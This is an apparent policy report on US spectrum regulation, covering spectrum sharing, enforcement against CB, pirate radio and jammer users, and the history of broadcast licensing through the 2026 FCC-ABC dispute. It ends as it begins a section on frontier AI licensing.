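The requirements get stricter as power per megahertz rises, the measure that matters most to a receiver on a narrow channel. An indoor router may send more total power than a geofenced device, but it must spread that power over about 320 MHz, and walls absorb much of it. The FCC can't check that routers stay indoors, so its rules make them awkward to use outdoors.

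AT&T, electric utilities, public-safety groups and broadcasters challenged the 2020 decision in court. They objected mainly to the indoor routers, since nobody could find and switch off millions of them if the FCC had underestimated the interference. The FCC relied partly on simulations showing that harm was unlikely, because most routers transmit only a small part of the time and few are in a link's path. The opponents stressed bad cases, such as a router near a window in line with a receiving antenna.

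In December 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld nearly all of the decision. The court accepted that the FCC had to prevent a significant risk of harmful interference but did not have to eliminate every risk. It sent back one question, about broadcasters' mobile equipment, and the FCC later kept its rules. The ruling shows that the FCC's judgment was reasonable on the evidence it had, which is less than proof that the routers are harmless.

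The FCC did not approve the first automated frequency coordination (AFC) systems for commercial use until 2024, after indoor routers had already arrived. *6GHz Wi-Fi update* (Bubley, 2026) cites data from the testing company Ookla showing that use of the band in the United States has risen sixfold since 2024. Europe lags, partly because it has opened less of the band, according to *New research shows 6GHz Wi-Fi is growing fast* (Bubley, 2026).

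In July 2026 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, let Wi-Fi use the frequencies from 6,585 to 7,125 MHz, but without priority. Telecompaper's *UK moves ahead with AFC-driven upper 6 GHz Wi-Fi* reports that automated frequency coordination (AFC) will reserve these frequencies for mobile networks wherever the networks need them. Wi-Fi can therefore use the band before the mobile networks are built, and Ofcom will not have to recall millions of routers later.

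### Pressure to auction both bands

The budget law Congress passed in July 2025 calls for 800 MHz of spectrum for licensed use. The FCC must auction 300 MHz, and NTIA must find another 500 MHz of federal spectrum, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The law protects two other bands from auction, but not CBRS or 6 GHz. Broadband Breakfast reports that Congress considered protecting 6 GHz but dropped the idea.

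Most of the early auctions will happen elsewhere. The FCC (2026) plans to sell 160 MHz just above the existing C-band by July 2027. *FCC Adviser Says More Spectrum Auction NPRMs Coming Soon* (Keith, 2026) reports that an adviser to the FCC chairman named three more bands, totaling 395 MHz, for auction in 2027. Together, the four bands would provide 555 MHz, leaving 245 MHz to find. Some of that could come from government spectrum near 4.4 GHz, but the gap helps explain why users of CBRS and 6 GHz are nervous.

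CBRS users also face a proposal to raise power limits. An FCC inquiry on the question closed to comments in November 2024 and was still pending in 2026. A base station with much higher power could drown out the small networks around it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t let big carriers wreck America’s most innovative spectrum band*, warns that data rates in factories could fall a thousandfold. That estimate comes from opponents of the proposal and depends on how close the new towers are, but higher power would clearly reduce data rates. AT&T had suggested moving CBRS to lower frequencies instead, but the Technology Policy Institute says the idea has gained little support, partly because of the cost. The same FCC adviser told the institute's panel that the agency had "more immediate goals".

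### When graded and revocable permission works

The FCC could match the level of permission to the potential harm because it could estimate that harm before a device transmitted. Power, antenna height and location predict most of the harm, and a laboratory can measure the power. When the FCC couldn't know where a device would be used, it set a limit low enough for almost any location.

The FCC also required the least of the devices it would find hardest to stop. A low-power indoor router never contacts a database, so the FCC has no way to switch it off. The FCC could accept this because each router can do little damage. It required devices that could do more damage to get permission that it could revoke.

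Withdrawing permission works only if the device stays connected and complies. A CBRS base station near the coast has to renew its permission every few minutes because a ship can arrive at any time. Daily checks are enough at 6 GHz because microwave links seldom move. In both bands, a device has to stop transmitting if it loses contact for too long, so nobody can keep it on the air by unplugging it from the internet. Somebody who replaced its software might still evade the check, and the FCC would have to find the transmitter, as it did in San Juan.

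Sharing also depends on someone running the database. Google will stop operating its CBRS system on June 10, 2027. Its customers must move to another operator by then, or their base stations will lose permission to transmit even if no radar is near. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Federated Wireless already had about 85 percent of the market in June 2026.

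## How are radio rules enforced, and when does enforcement fail?

A CBRS database can shut down a base station by not renewing its permission to transmit. Most transmitters aren't connected to such a database, so the FCC has to put pressure on a person or a company instead. It can do this at several points, from a device's manufacture to its operation.

| Who | What the FCC can do | Where this tends to fail |
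|---|---|---|
| Maker or importer | Refuse approval, stop sales, require changes to new units | Makers abroad with no business in the US to lose |
| Seller | Ban advertising and sale, fine the shop or website | Websites that mail small parcels from other countries |
| Network operator | Order it to retune or switch off equipment | Devices that work without a network |
| Property owner | Warn, then fine, an owner who knowingly lets a pirate station operate | Stations that move to another building |
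| Individual user | Warn, fine, seize equipment, ask for prosecution | Users who are numerous, anonymous or unable to pay |

Pressure on makers and sellers of radio equipment can prevent interference. Action against a user usually starts with a complaint, and then somebody has to find the transmitter.

### Finding a transmitter by its signal

A radio can't transmit without revealing where it is. Engineers use an antenna that responds differently to signals from different directions, and turn it to find the direction of the transmitter. One such bearing gives a line on the map but no distance. A bearing from another place gives a line that crosses it. The distance from the first position to the transmitter is

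$$r = \frac{L \sin\beta}{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Here $L$ is the distance between the two positions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles between the line joining the positions and the bearings taken at the first and second. If the positions are 2 kilometers apart and the angles are 60 and 70 degrees, the transmitter is about 2.5 kilometers from the first position.

An error of 2 degrees at that distance moves the line by about 86 meters, which could put it on the wrong apartment building. Engineers therefore drive closer and measure again. At 100 meters, the same error moves the line by only 3.5 meters. Buildings also reflect signals and can produce false bearings, so a city search may take many measurements.

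Enforcers have plenty of time to locate a station that plays music all evening, but not a truck driver who talks for ten seconds and keeps moving.

### The citizens band boom

In 1958 the FCC opened the modern citizens band, or CB, for short-distance voice messages by businesses and private individuals. Every operator needed a license. GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit for Congress, found that applicants did not have to show that they needed a license and that an examiner spent about two minutes on each application. Operators had to follow more than 100 regulations, which prohibited chatting as a hobby from 1965 and required operators to announce their call signs.

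CB took off in 1974, when truck drivers became known for using it to warn one another about police radar. The number of licenses rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, and they covered almost 6 million transmitters. In *C B Radio*, Quello (1976), a member of the FCC, admitted that the boom had surprised the agency. Applications were then arriving at about 600,000 a month. At two minutes each, they would have occupied about 125 full-time examiners.

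Many users ignored the rules. The FCC cited 9,600 violations in fiscal 1974, a quarter of them for failing to give a call sign. People called themselves Silver Fox or Mule Skinner instead, so the FCC often heard a violation but couldn't tell who had committed it. Engineers had to search for violators with direction-finding vehicles, and GAO's auditors saw them take as long as an hour to find one. The FCC wanted 13 traveling teams and could afford four. Four teams each working five hours a night, 200 nights a year, and finding one violator an hour would have found 4,000 a year.

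Fines did little to make up for the small chance of getting caught. In fiscal years 1972 to 1974, the FCC assessed $488,000 in fines on CB users and collected $105,902. Operators paid at least part of 61 percent of the fines, but the FCC routinely cut a $100 fine to $25. If the people who paid owed the average amount, these reductions explain about half of the shortfall, and refusal to pay explains the rest. US attorneys rarely sued over such small sums.

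The FCC could not fine unlicensed operators, so it sent them warning letters and referred only the worst cases for criminal prosecution. When it inspected trucks with CB radios, nearly 57 percent of the operators had no license. Skipping the license was rational, because a license exposed its holder to fines without providing a channel or protection from other users.

This hurt law-abiding users. Of the business licensees GAO surveyed, 62 percent completed half or fewer of their calls on the first attempt. Among those who did not plan to renew their licenses, 80 percent blamed hobby chatter. Overuse spoiled the band, as it did the unmanaged pasture in Hardin's example, even though the band had licenses and a long rulebook.

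The FCC tried to move enforcement toward manufacturers. In January 1975 it banned the sale of CB amplifiers, which cost less than $85 and raised a radio's power about tenfold. It also considered making every new transmitter send an identifying code, but estimated that it would take six to eight years before most radios in use had one. Somebody would also have had to record each resale, and some users would have disabled the code.

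Meanwhile the FCC gave up rules it could not enforce. In August 1975 it took chatting off the list of prohibited uses. Congress gave the FCC the power to fine unlicensed operators in 1978, and *Public Law 97-259* (1982) let the agency replace individual CB licenses with general rules. The FCC ended the license requirement in 1983, by which time the fad was over, according to the encyclopedia entry *Citizens Band (CB) Radio*.

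CB users must still follow rules. The FCC says anyone may now operate a CB station except foreign governments, federal agencies and people under an FCC cease-and-desist order. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the FCC replaced millions of specific permits with a general permit that it can withdraw from an individual.

Applicants for a CB license never had to prove their fitness, and the license hadn't helped the FCC find violators, so little was lost when the FCC dropped it. This doesn't show that dropping it improved behavior. Fewer people were using the band by then, and most of those who remained later switched to mobile phones.

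### Pirate radio and the fines nobody counts

A pirate station broadcasts without a license in or next to the AM or FM band. It can drown out licensed stations, including their emergency alerts. Running one is cheap. In a piece for Brookings, Wheeler recalls that one station the FCC shut down while he was chairman consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic.

Congress responded with the PIRATE Act of January 2020. It raised the maximum fine to $100,000 for a single violation and $2 million in total, and required yearly sweeps of the five markets with the most pirates. It also let the FCC penalize property owners who knowingly allow a pirate station on their premises. But in its second report on the law, the FCC (2022) noted that Congress had provided none of the estimated $11 million cost of this work. The sweeps began in late 2022.

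Adjusted for inflation, the limits reached $122,661 a day and $2,453,218 in total in 2025. They are unchanged in 2026 because a government shutdown interrupted the price data needed for the next adjustment, according to Coats (2026) in *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels*.

The latest figures, from the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026), cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

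| Action | Number | Total amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fines imposed | 6 | $3.55 million |
| Fines proposed | 10 | $750,000 |
| Settlements | 3 | $26,000, plus $969,000 if the operators break the terms |
| Warnings to property owners and managers | 28 | None |

One case makes up two-thirds of the fines imposed. A man in North Miami with a long record of violations broadcast on 22 days in 2023. The FCC (2025) multiplied those days by the daily maximum then in force, $119,555, to get $2.63 million, then reduced the fine to the legal limit of $2.39 million.

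The FCC does not tell Congress how much of this money it has collected. If an operator doesn't pay, the case goes to the Justice Department, which decides whether a lawsuit is worth the effort. The department did not answer questions from the trade publication Radio World about how it chooses which cases to pursue or how many it has received. A Radio World editor who has followed the fines for years called their collection "problematic to say the least" and guessed that the department had higher priorities.

 

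According to Radio World, the FCC fined a New York pirate radio operator $20,000 in 2015, and he never paid. US marshals seized the station's equipment in 2016, but years later the FCC ordered him to pay a new fine.

A Supreme Court decision has made the weakness plainer. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reports that the Court voted 8 to 1 on June 4, 2026, to uphold the FCC's procedure for imposing fines. The FCC can impose a fine without a jury, but anyone who refuses to pay gets a jury trial if the Justice Department sues, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *SCOTUS Sides With FCC Over Carrier Fines* (2026). A pirate can therefore ignore the fine and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. AT&T and Verizon, which brought the case, hold licenses worth billions of dollars and deal with the FCC every week, and they paid their fines before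 challenging them.

Recent cases still move slowly. In July 2026 the FCC fined a man in Waterbury, Connecticut, $40,000; he had essentially ignored its notice for 18 months (Jacobson, 2026, *'Poderosa' Punch*). In October it confirmed three fines of $20,000 each and refused one operator's plea for leniency (McLane, 2026, *FCC Declines Leniency for Massachusetts Radio Pirate*). Radio Ink's *FCC Affirms $60K in Pirate Radio Fines in the Northeast* (2026) calls collecting those fines "the open question".

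Higher maximum fines probably add little deterrence. To somebody with $5,000 in the bank, a fine of $2.39 million is much the same as one of $40,000. The settlements look better designed. One operator in Brockton, Massachusetts, agreed to pay $10,000 and stay off the air, and will owe another $587,775 if he breaks the terms during the next twenty years. The FCC can check whether he is broadcasting by listening.

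Property owners are also a more promising target than pirates because they are easy to identify, own something valuable, and can't move the building. *FCC Targets New York City Landlords Over 105.5 FM Signal* (Langan, 2026) reports that the FCC sent a notice in November 2026 to a couple who own a Brooklyn apartment complex. Sending such a notice takes few resources once FCC engineers have found the station.

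The purpose of enforcement is to stop interference, so unpaid fines don't prove that it failed. A better measure would be how many pirate stations are on the air each year and how long they last. The FCC doesn't give those numbers in its report, though it acknowledges that stations often stop broadcasting for a while and then return.

### Altered routers

Wi-Fi equipment posed a different problem for the FCC, because software can change what an approved device does. After Wi-Fi devices interfered with airport weather radar, the FCC pursued companies that had installed them. It proposed fines of $202,000 against Towerstream in 2013 and $25,000 against each of three internet providers in Puerto Rico in 2019. The Puerto Rican cases came ten years after engineers first investigated this kind of interference in San Juan.

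The FCC also asked manufacturers to make tampering harder. In March 2015 it issued software security requirements for 5 GHz devices and asked makers to explain how they kept users from installing unauthorized software. One question named DD-WRT, a popular replacement for the software that comes with a router. People install such programs to fix security holes the maker hasn't fixed, add features or build neighborhood networks.

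Manufacturers could have locked only the frequency and power settings. But many routers ran the radio and everything else on one chip, and it was cheaper to lock the whole device. Manufacturers also risked a fine only if they locked too little. Some therefore blocked replacement software altogether, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes as an unintended consequence of the policy. The FCC revised its guidance in November 2015 and explained that it did not intend to ban such software.

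TP-Link, a large maker of home routers, was among those that had locked their products. In August 2016 it settled a separate case with the FCC for $200,000. As CommLawBlog (2016) explains, countries allow Wi-Fi different channels and power levels, and a maker would rather build one model with a country setting than a separate one for each. TP-Link had let American users change that setting, and by choosing another country they could make the router exceed its approved power on some 2.4 GHz channels.

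TP-Link agreed to stop selling the noncompliant routers and ensure that new ones met the limits, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. It also promised to work with open-source programmers and chip makers so that customers could install other software on its routers. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) points out that this promise had little to do with the violation, which was at 2.4 GHz, while the disputed rules covered 5 GHz. The FCC was using the case to repair damage from its own policy, but the promise bound only one company.

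The penalty was small. If TP-Link had sold a million of the routers, it would have come to 20 cents each. The FCC has reached similar settlements with other companies, including one for $240,000 with ASUSTeK, according to its *Equipment Marketing* page. The threat of having to stop sales probably matters more to such companies than the fine.

### Jammers from abroad

A jammer transmits noise to block other people's phones, GPS receivers or Wi-Fi. American law bans using jammers or selling them to the public, so no maker can get one approved. If a foreign seller ignores the ban, regulators therefore have no approval to revoke.

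In 2014 the FCC proposed a fine of $34.9 million against C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese company whose website offered 285 models of signal jammer to American customers. Undercover FCC staff had bought ten of the company's jammers. The FCC imposed the full fine in 2016, but it has little power over a company whose staff, inventory and bank accounts are in another country. Customs officers can seize jammers at the border if they recognize them among millions of small parcels.

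The FCC catches jammer users one at a time. A New Jersey truck driver used a GPS jammer to hide his location from his employer, and it disrupted a landing system at Newark airport. In 2013 the FCC proposed fining him $31,875. In Florida, a commuter kept a phone jammer in his car because he disliked people talking on the phone while they drove. The carrier MetroPCS noticed that its towers along his route had trouble during the morning and evening rush. FCC agents traced the signal to his car in 2013, but by then he had been jamming for well over a year. The FCC proposed fining him $48,000.

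### Before the sale or after the harm

Checking devices before sale costs much less per device than checking them afterward. Suppose testing a router model costs $10,000 and the maker sells a million units, so the test costs a cent per router. If an engineer paid $50 an hour spent an hour checking each router in its owner's home, the total would be $50 million. Testing before sale also protects neighbors who would never have known whom to complain about.

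But a test can be unrealistic, as the first radar test was, and it can only cover the device as it leaves the factory. TP-Link's routers stayed within the limits until a user picked the wrong country. In both cases the FCC learned of the problem after people had bought the equipment, then used what it learned to change the next models. Enforcement after the harm is slow and catches few people, but the FCC needed it to find the problems its tests had missed.

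Enforcement works best against someone who can be found and has something to lose. A license can help, since the FCC knows who holds it. In January 2025, the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) fined a licensed amateur operator in Idaho $34,000 for transmitting on a Forest Service frequency while crews were directing aircraft over a wildfire. But the license did not stop him, and the fine came more than three years after the fire.

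### Are unlicensed bands ungoverned?

Unlicensed bands have rules, although some critics of open spectrum treat them as if they had none. Part 15 sets technical limits, but these matter only if people follow them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues borrow the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between "rules in form", which are written down, and "rules in use", which people follow.

Judged by how well users follow the rules, CB in 1975 was less governed than Wi-Fi is today. CB users were licensed and subject to over 100 regulations, which they broke freely. Most owners of Wi-Fi routers have never read a radio rule but obey nearly all of them, because the manufacturer built the rules into the device. Pirate radio operates in the FM band even though every full-power station there needs a license.

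The claim is partly right, because FCC rules mainly protect licensed services from unlicensed devices. They do much less to protect unlicensed users from one another, as the dispute over LTE-U showed, and leave most decisions about how those users share a band to engineers.

### What enforcement depended on

Radio enforcement worked best where a few manufacturers supplied millions of users and wanted to keep selling in the United States. A change to one company's software could then reach every new router it made. The FCC had far less success with jammers, whose sellers were small, foreign and easily replaced.

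Radio rules were also easier to enforce because radios are physical goods. Someone has to build them and ship them across a border, and marshals can seize them. The router dispute began over software, where this control was weakest because users could download new software without buying or importing anything.

Engineers can trace a transmitter by its emissions. Finding a CB user could take an hour, and the Florida jammer went undetected for more than a year, but both had to keep transmitting to get what they wanted, which gave engineers repeated chances to find them.

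Finally, the interference stops when somebody switches the device off, so the FCC can still end the harm even if it acts late. When the government seizes a pirate's transmitter, listeners get their station back even if he never pays a fine, at least until he buys another transmitter.

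## What did regulators do with the power to grant and refuse licenses?

The FCC has to find a pirate station before it can silence it, but it can silence a licensed station by refusing to renew the license. Critics say that the FCC and its predecessor used this power to protect established companies and to punish broadcasters for what they said, and that the agencies chose licensees badly.

### The stations that lost out in 1928

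When the Federal Radio Commission began work in 1927, the broadcast band was overcrowded. On July 1 of that year, 698 stations shared 90 channels, almost eight to a channel. Some took turns, but when two stations used a channel at once, listeners far from both could hear a loud whistle. The commission's second annual report (Federal Radio Commission, 1928) said this was ruining reception in rural areas.

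The commission issued licenses for only 60 days at first, then extended them for a month or two at a time. In 1928 it told 164 stations, more than half of them in the Midwest, to show that keeping them on the air would serve the public interest. It heard their cases in Washington over two weeks in July.

| Outcome | Stations |
|---|---|
| No action against the station | 81 |
| Lower power | 12 |
| Probation | 4 |
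| Survived by merging with another station | 5 |
| Closed by the commission | 26 |
| Closed after failing to defend the license | 32 |
| Gave up the license | 4 |

Of the 62 stations that closed, 36 never argued their case. Some may have had no case to make, but a trip to Washington took a far larger share of a small Nebraska station's income than of a network's. About 14 stations sent written statements instead of making the trip.

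Congress had told the commission to divide licenses, power and airtime equally among five regions, so the commission reorganized the whole band that fall. A group of engineers recommended putting only one station on each of 50 channels, so that people on distant farms could hear those stations. The industry's trade associations wanted as few changes as the law allowed. The commission created 24 of these "clear-channel" stations, and 21 of them had ties to a national network.

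The commission may not have set out to help the networks. It asked stations about their record of service and their resources for making programs, and a rich station had better answers than a church or a college. The shift toward commercial owners had also begun earlier. After the Commerce Department stopped issuing licenses in 1925, businesses bought stations from religious and educational groups. But the critics have a good case about the best channels, because interference explains why some stations had to close or share time, not why the large ones kept those channels.

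### FM and the cellular telephone

FM radio, which Edwin Armstrong developed in the 1930s, had much less static than AM. The FCC approved FM in 1940 and called it "one of the most significant" recent contributions to radio. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1940) reported that FM's promoters expected it to replace most existing stations within seven to ten years, and that many broadcasters privately feared the competition. FM's audience did not overtake AM's until the late 1970s.

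FM's worst setback came in 1945, when the FCC moved it from 42–50 MHz to 88–108 MHz. The move made several hundred thousand receivers useless and forced stations to replace their transmitters. The FCC said signals in the old band would sometimes travel too far and interfere with distant stations, but Armstrong disputed this. The FCC also let AM owners run the same programs on their FM stations, so listeners had little reason to buy an FM set. The FCC began to restrict this duplication in the 1960s, and FM then grew quickly.

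The magazine Reason (2024) is partly right to blame regulation for holding FM back for decades, but World War II also stopped the production of radios, and much of the money and attention then went to television. The new FM band was also two and a half times as wide as the old one, which helped FM in the long run.

Cellular telephony is the stronger example. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with a low-power base station, so it can reuse the same frequencies many times. Engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs described the idea in 1947. The FCC opened its main inquiry in 1968, set aside frequencies in 1974 and let the first commercial network start in Chicago in 1983. For much of that time, the FCC reserved the frequencies for television channels that few stations used.

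AT&T wanted to run the cellular system alone, and smaller radio companies and the equipment maker Motorola objected. That dispute gave the FCC one good reason to hesitate. After years of argument, the FCC decided to license two companies in each market, which was better for customers than a monopoly.

In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated that a delay of roughly a decade had cost the United States $86 billion. Jerry Hausman, another economist, later put the loss to consumers at tens of billions of dollars a year. His method treats a missing service as one with a price so high that nobody buys it. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly loss is

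$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^* - p)\,q$$

Here $p$ is the price people would have paid, $q$ is the number of subscribers at that price, and $p^*$ is the price at which the last subscriber would give up the service. If 5 million people would have paid $1,000 a year and $p^*$ is $3,000, the loss is $5 billion a year.

No carrier ever charged $p^*$, so economists have to estimate it by extending a demand curve beyond observed prices. They also have to decide when the service could have started. Japan had a commercial network in 1979 and the Nordic countries had one in 1981, so the United States was about four years behind the leader. A network that opened in 1973 would have had bulky, expensive phones and fewer customers. The delay was certainly costly, but the $86 billion estimate depends on an optimistic starting date.

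### Licenses and what broadcasters said

The 1927 Act forbade censorship, but it also required the commission to judge whether a station served the public interest. In 1930 the commission refused to renew the license of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor famous for transplanting goat glands into men. On the air, he read letters from listeners he had never examined and prescribed his own numbered remedies. A court upheld the refusal. Few people would now defend Brinkley's station, but the commission closed it because of its programs.

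Regulators also used this power for worse purposes. According to a Cato Institute article, the commission rejected a 1930 application for a station from the Kansas City American, a Black-owned newspaper, on the ground that a station should serve the "general population." The article also describes two Chicago stations that lost their frequency in 1933 to a rival whose programs stressed loyalty to the nation. That example is weaker, because the commission's legal ground was that Illinois had more than its share of stations and Indiana had less.

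The FCC's fairness doctrine, announced in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. A related rule gave people the right to reply to personal attacks. In 1964 a Pennsylvania station carried a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who asked for free time to answer. The station refused. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against the station, holding that because frequencies were scarce, the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters.

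The fairness doctrine was meant to put more views on the air, but a station could avoid giving free replies by dropping controversial programs. The Cato article says the Johnson administration used the doctrine in 1964 against Dan Smoot, a conservative broadcaster who had accused the president of exploiting the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Stations had to air the administration's answer for free, and many became warier of such criticism. According to Radio Ink's *Inserra*, which summarizes the views of the Cato analyst David Inserra, the Nixon White House used FCC threats against the television networks, and officials reported back that "ABC will do anything we want." The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

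### The pressure on ABC

In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel and said that the companies could act "the easy way or the hard way." The following March, according to *The Government Shouldn’t License Speech* (Jamison, 2026), he responded to coverage of the war with Iran by telling broadcasters to "correct course before their license renewals come up."

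In April 2026, President Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel after another joke. A day later, the FCC ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for license renewal. Their renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028 (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). ABC (2026) called the order unprecedented in its complaint.

The FCC gave a different reason, saying it was investigating whether ABC's parent company, Disney, had discriminated unlawfully through its diversity practices. It told the court that an injunction would "hobble" the investigation, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

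On November 25 federal judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation and wrote, "This is not a close case." She refused ABC's request for a broader ban on FCC pressure because ABC had not said what other threats it expected (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC says the ruling is wrong and expects to win.

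The agency had more power than Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, suggested when she called it a "paper tiger" after the ruling. The order stood for almost seven months, and ABC belongs to a company that can afford a long lawsuit. A threat can also work when the chance of losing a license is tiny. Suppose a group of stations is worth $1 billion and a provocative show earns $5 million more than its replacement would. If the show adds a 1 percent chance of losing the licenses, the expected loss is $10 million, so a cautious owner cancels it.

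The FCC can pressure broadcasters when they are sold as well as when they renew their licenses, because it must approve the transfer of licenses to the new owner. Inserra points out that while seeking approval to merge with CBS's owner, Paramount, Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias at CBS News.

### The FCC's justification

On May 28, 2026, the day ABC filed its applications under protest, the FCC (2026) published a notice about broadcasters' duties. It quotes *Red Lion* to say that a license confers "only the temporary privilege" of using a frequency, and adds that no broadcaster has a right to one.

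The notice explains that only one television station can use a channel in a given area, so the government has to pick one and exclude everyone else. The winner pays nothing for the frequencies, although mobile carriers bid $19.8 billion for former television channels in an auction that ended in 2017. In return for the license, the station must serve its community. Newspapers and streaming services have no such duty, because the government did not choose them over their rivals. In *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026), Carr says that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people."

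This argument makes it reasonable to ask broadcasters to give something back, such as paying a fee, carrying emergency alerts or offering airtime to candidates on equal terms. But it is a poor reason to let officials decide whether a particular joke or war report serves the public. Many current owners also bought their stations at a market price, so the person who got the frequency for free may have sold the station decades ago.

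Scarcity has also become a weaker reason to license broadcasters. Inserra gives the example of Stephen Colbert, who kept an interview with a Senate candidate off CBS because of equal-time rules and put it on YouTube instead. It drew more than 5.3 million views there in under 48 hours, about twice his usual television audience.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

For more than fifty years, when several qualified applicants wanted the same license, the government held a comparative hearing. The applicants' lawyers argued over whose ownership, management and plans would best serve the public. The criteria were hard to apply consistently. In 1993 a federal court struck down a main one, a preference for owners who would run the station themselves, because the FCC had no evidence that it led to better service.

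Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that licensing hearings were wasteful and political and didn't produce the public benefits their defenders promised. He cites an estimate that about 80 percent of VHF television stations' profits came from holding a scarce license. Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel who had once championed public-interest duties, concluded that the renewal system "is, and has long been, a failure."

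The FCC awarded cellular licenses in the 30 largest markets through hearings, then switched to lotteries for the remaining 1,408. Applicants had to show they could build a network, but firms known as application mills mass-produced the paperwork. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, or about 280 per license. If a license could be resold for $1 million, a one-in-280 chance of winning it was worth about $3,600, so it made sense to pay a mill $2,000 for an application. Hazlett estimates the total waste at $500 million to $1 billion. One group won the license for Cape Cod and soon sold it to a phone company for about $41 million.

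The lotteries removed favoritism, since officials could not use licenses to reward friends or punish critics. But they gave public property to lucky speculators and delayed construction while the licenses passed to companies that could build the networks.

Congress authorized auctions in 1993. The first began on July 25, 1994, and sold ten national paging licenses for $617 million in five days. Bidders had to back their plans with money, and the government received much of the value that had previously gone to speculators. By April 1996 auctions had raised over $20 billion.

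Auctions could still go wrong. The FCC let small businesses pay for one set of mobile licenses in installments, and some bid far more than they could raise. The largest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt, and its frequencies sat mostly unused for years while it fought the FCC over them in court.

Auctions also left much of the licensing system unchanged. Congress at first excluded broadcasting from them. Most new commercial stations have had to bid for their licenses since 1997, so Jamison's statement that the FCC still awards broadcast licenses through "beauty contests" is out of date for them. Existing stations still renew their licenses for free, and the FCC still judges whether they have served the public interest.

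Auctions also did not decide what each band was for. In The American Interest in 2017, Hazlett complained that regulators still allocated most useful spectrum much as they had in 1927. An auction in 1974 could have found the best cellular company, but an auction in 1960 would not have helped, because the FCC was then reserving the frequencies for television.

### What licensing did well

Mobile licenses last ten years or more, and a carrier that has built its network and followed the rules can normally count on renewal. This security makes it safer to invest in towers, but it also makes carriers harder for officials to control. Hazlett argues that broadcasters gave in to "regulation by raised eyebrow," in which an official only has to hint at displeasure, because their rights were insecure. A regulator can't offer investors a dependable right and also stay free to revoke it for vague reasons.

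Licensing also gives the government someone to hold responsible. In 2007 a Sacramento radio station ran a water-drinking contest, and a contestant died. The FCC later ordered a hearing on whether the station deserved renewal, and its owner gave up the license. The license was worth far more than any likely fine, so the owner had a strong reason to take the hearing seriously.

Some license conditions protected people who had little other power. In Jackson, Mississippi, the television station WLBT favored segregation and kept civil rights supporters off the air. Local Black residents and the United Church of Christ challenged its license renewal in the 1960s. The FCC renewed the license, but a federal court overruled it in 1969. Licensing gave viewers a way to remove a station that had abused them, although the regulator had defended the station.

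Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, is less positive about such conditions. He says in his Brookings article that the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop its expectations of diversity and fairness.

### Exclusivity and discretion

These complaints have two causes, exclusivity and discretion. Exclusivity produces windfalls and shields incumbents from competition, even if officials behave perfectly. Discretion lets officials decide a case by their own judgment, which allows favoritism and political pressure even if there is room for every applicant.

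| | Limited number of licenses | No limit on the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear test, price or draw** | Mobile licenses sold at auction; cellular lotteries | Amateur radio exams; most router approvals |
| **Official judgment** | Broadcast licenses awarded by hearing | Equipment approvals that officials can refuse on national-security grounds |

Broadcast hearings had both problems, and each made the other worse. Scarcity made a license valuable, so its holder had more to lose by offending an official. The official's judgment also mattered more because a rejected applicant had nowhere else to go.

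The cellular lotteries ended favoritism but still created windfalls. Licensing without a limit on the number of licenses would avoid most of the windfalls, but officials could still delay a company they disliked or approve a friend's application with little scrutiny. Critics already accuse the federal officials who review AI models of favoritism.

The FCC's defense of content duties depends on licenses being exclusive. If anyone who passed a test could have a license, the agency would need another reason for each condition, such as preventing a specific harm.

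### Vague standards, renewals and fixed numbers

The worst abuses depended on a vague standard. Regulators could interpret "public interest" to mean a clear signal, useful local news or agreement with the administration. Amateur radio operators face less political pressure because an examiner can't fail them for their opinions if they answer the technical questions correctly.

Renewals gave officials repeated chances to apply that standard. In 1927 a station could lose its license within 60 days. Broadcast licenses now last up to eight years, and since 1996 the FCC has not been allowed to compare a station with rivals who want its frequency. Both changes made licenses more secure, but the FCC can still try to bring a renewal forward by years, as it did with the ABC order.

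Because the number of licenses was fixed, each one was valuable enough to fight over. Incumbents had a reason to lobby against newcomers, and broadcasters had a reason to comply with official demands that they might have defeated in court. The next regular round of broadcast renewals begins in June 2027.

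## What would a frontier AI license require, and how would it treat open weights?

The FCC had to issue a written order under a licensing statute before it could review ABC's licenses early, and ABC could challenge that order in court. No federal statute requires a license to release an AI model. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two most powerful models. OpenAI also held back the wide release of a new model at the government's request. Members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would give such decisions a legal basis.

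### The proposals of 2023

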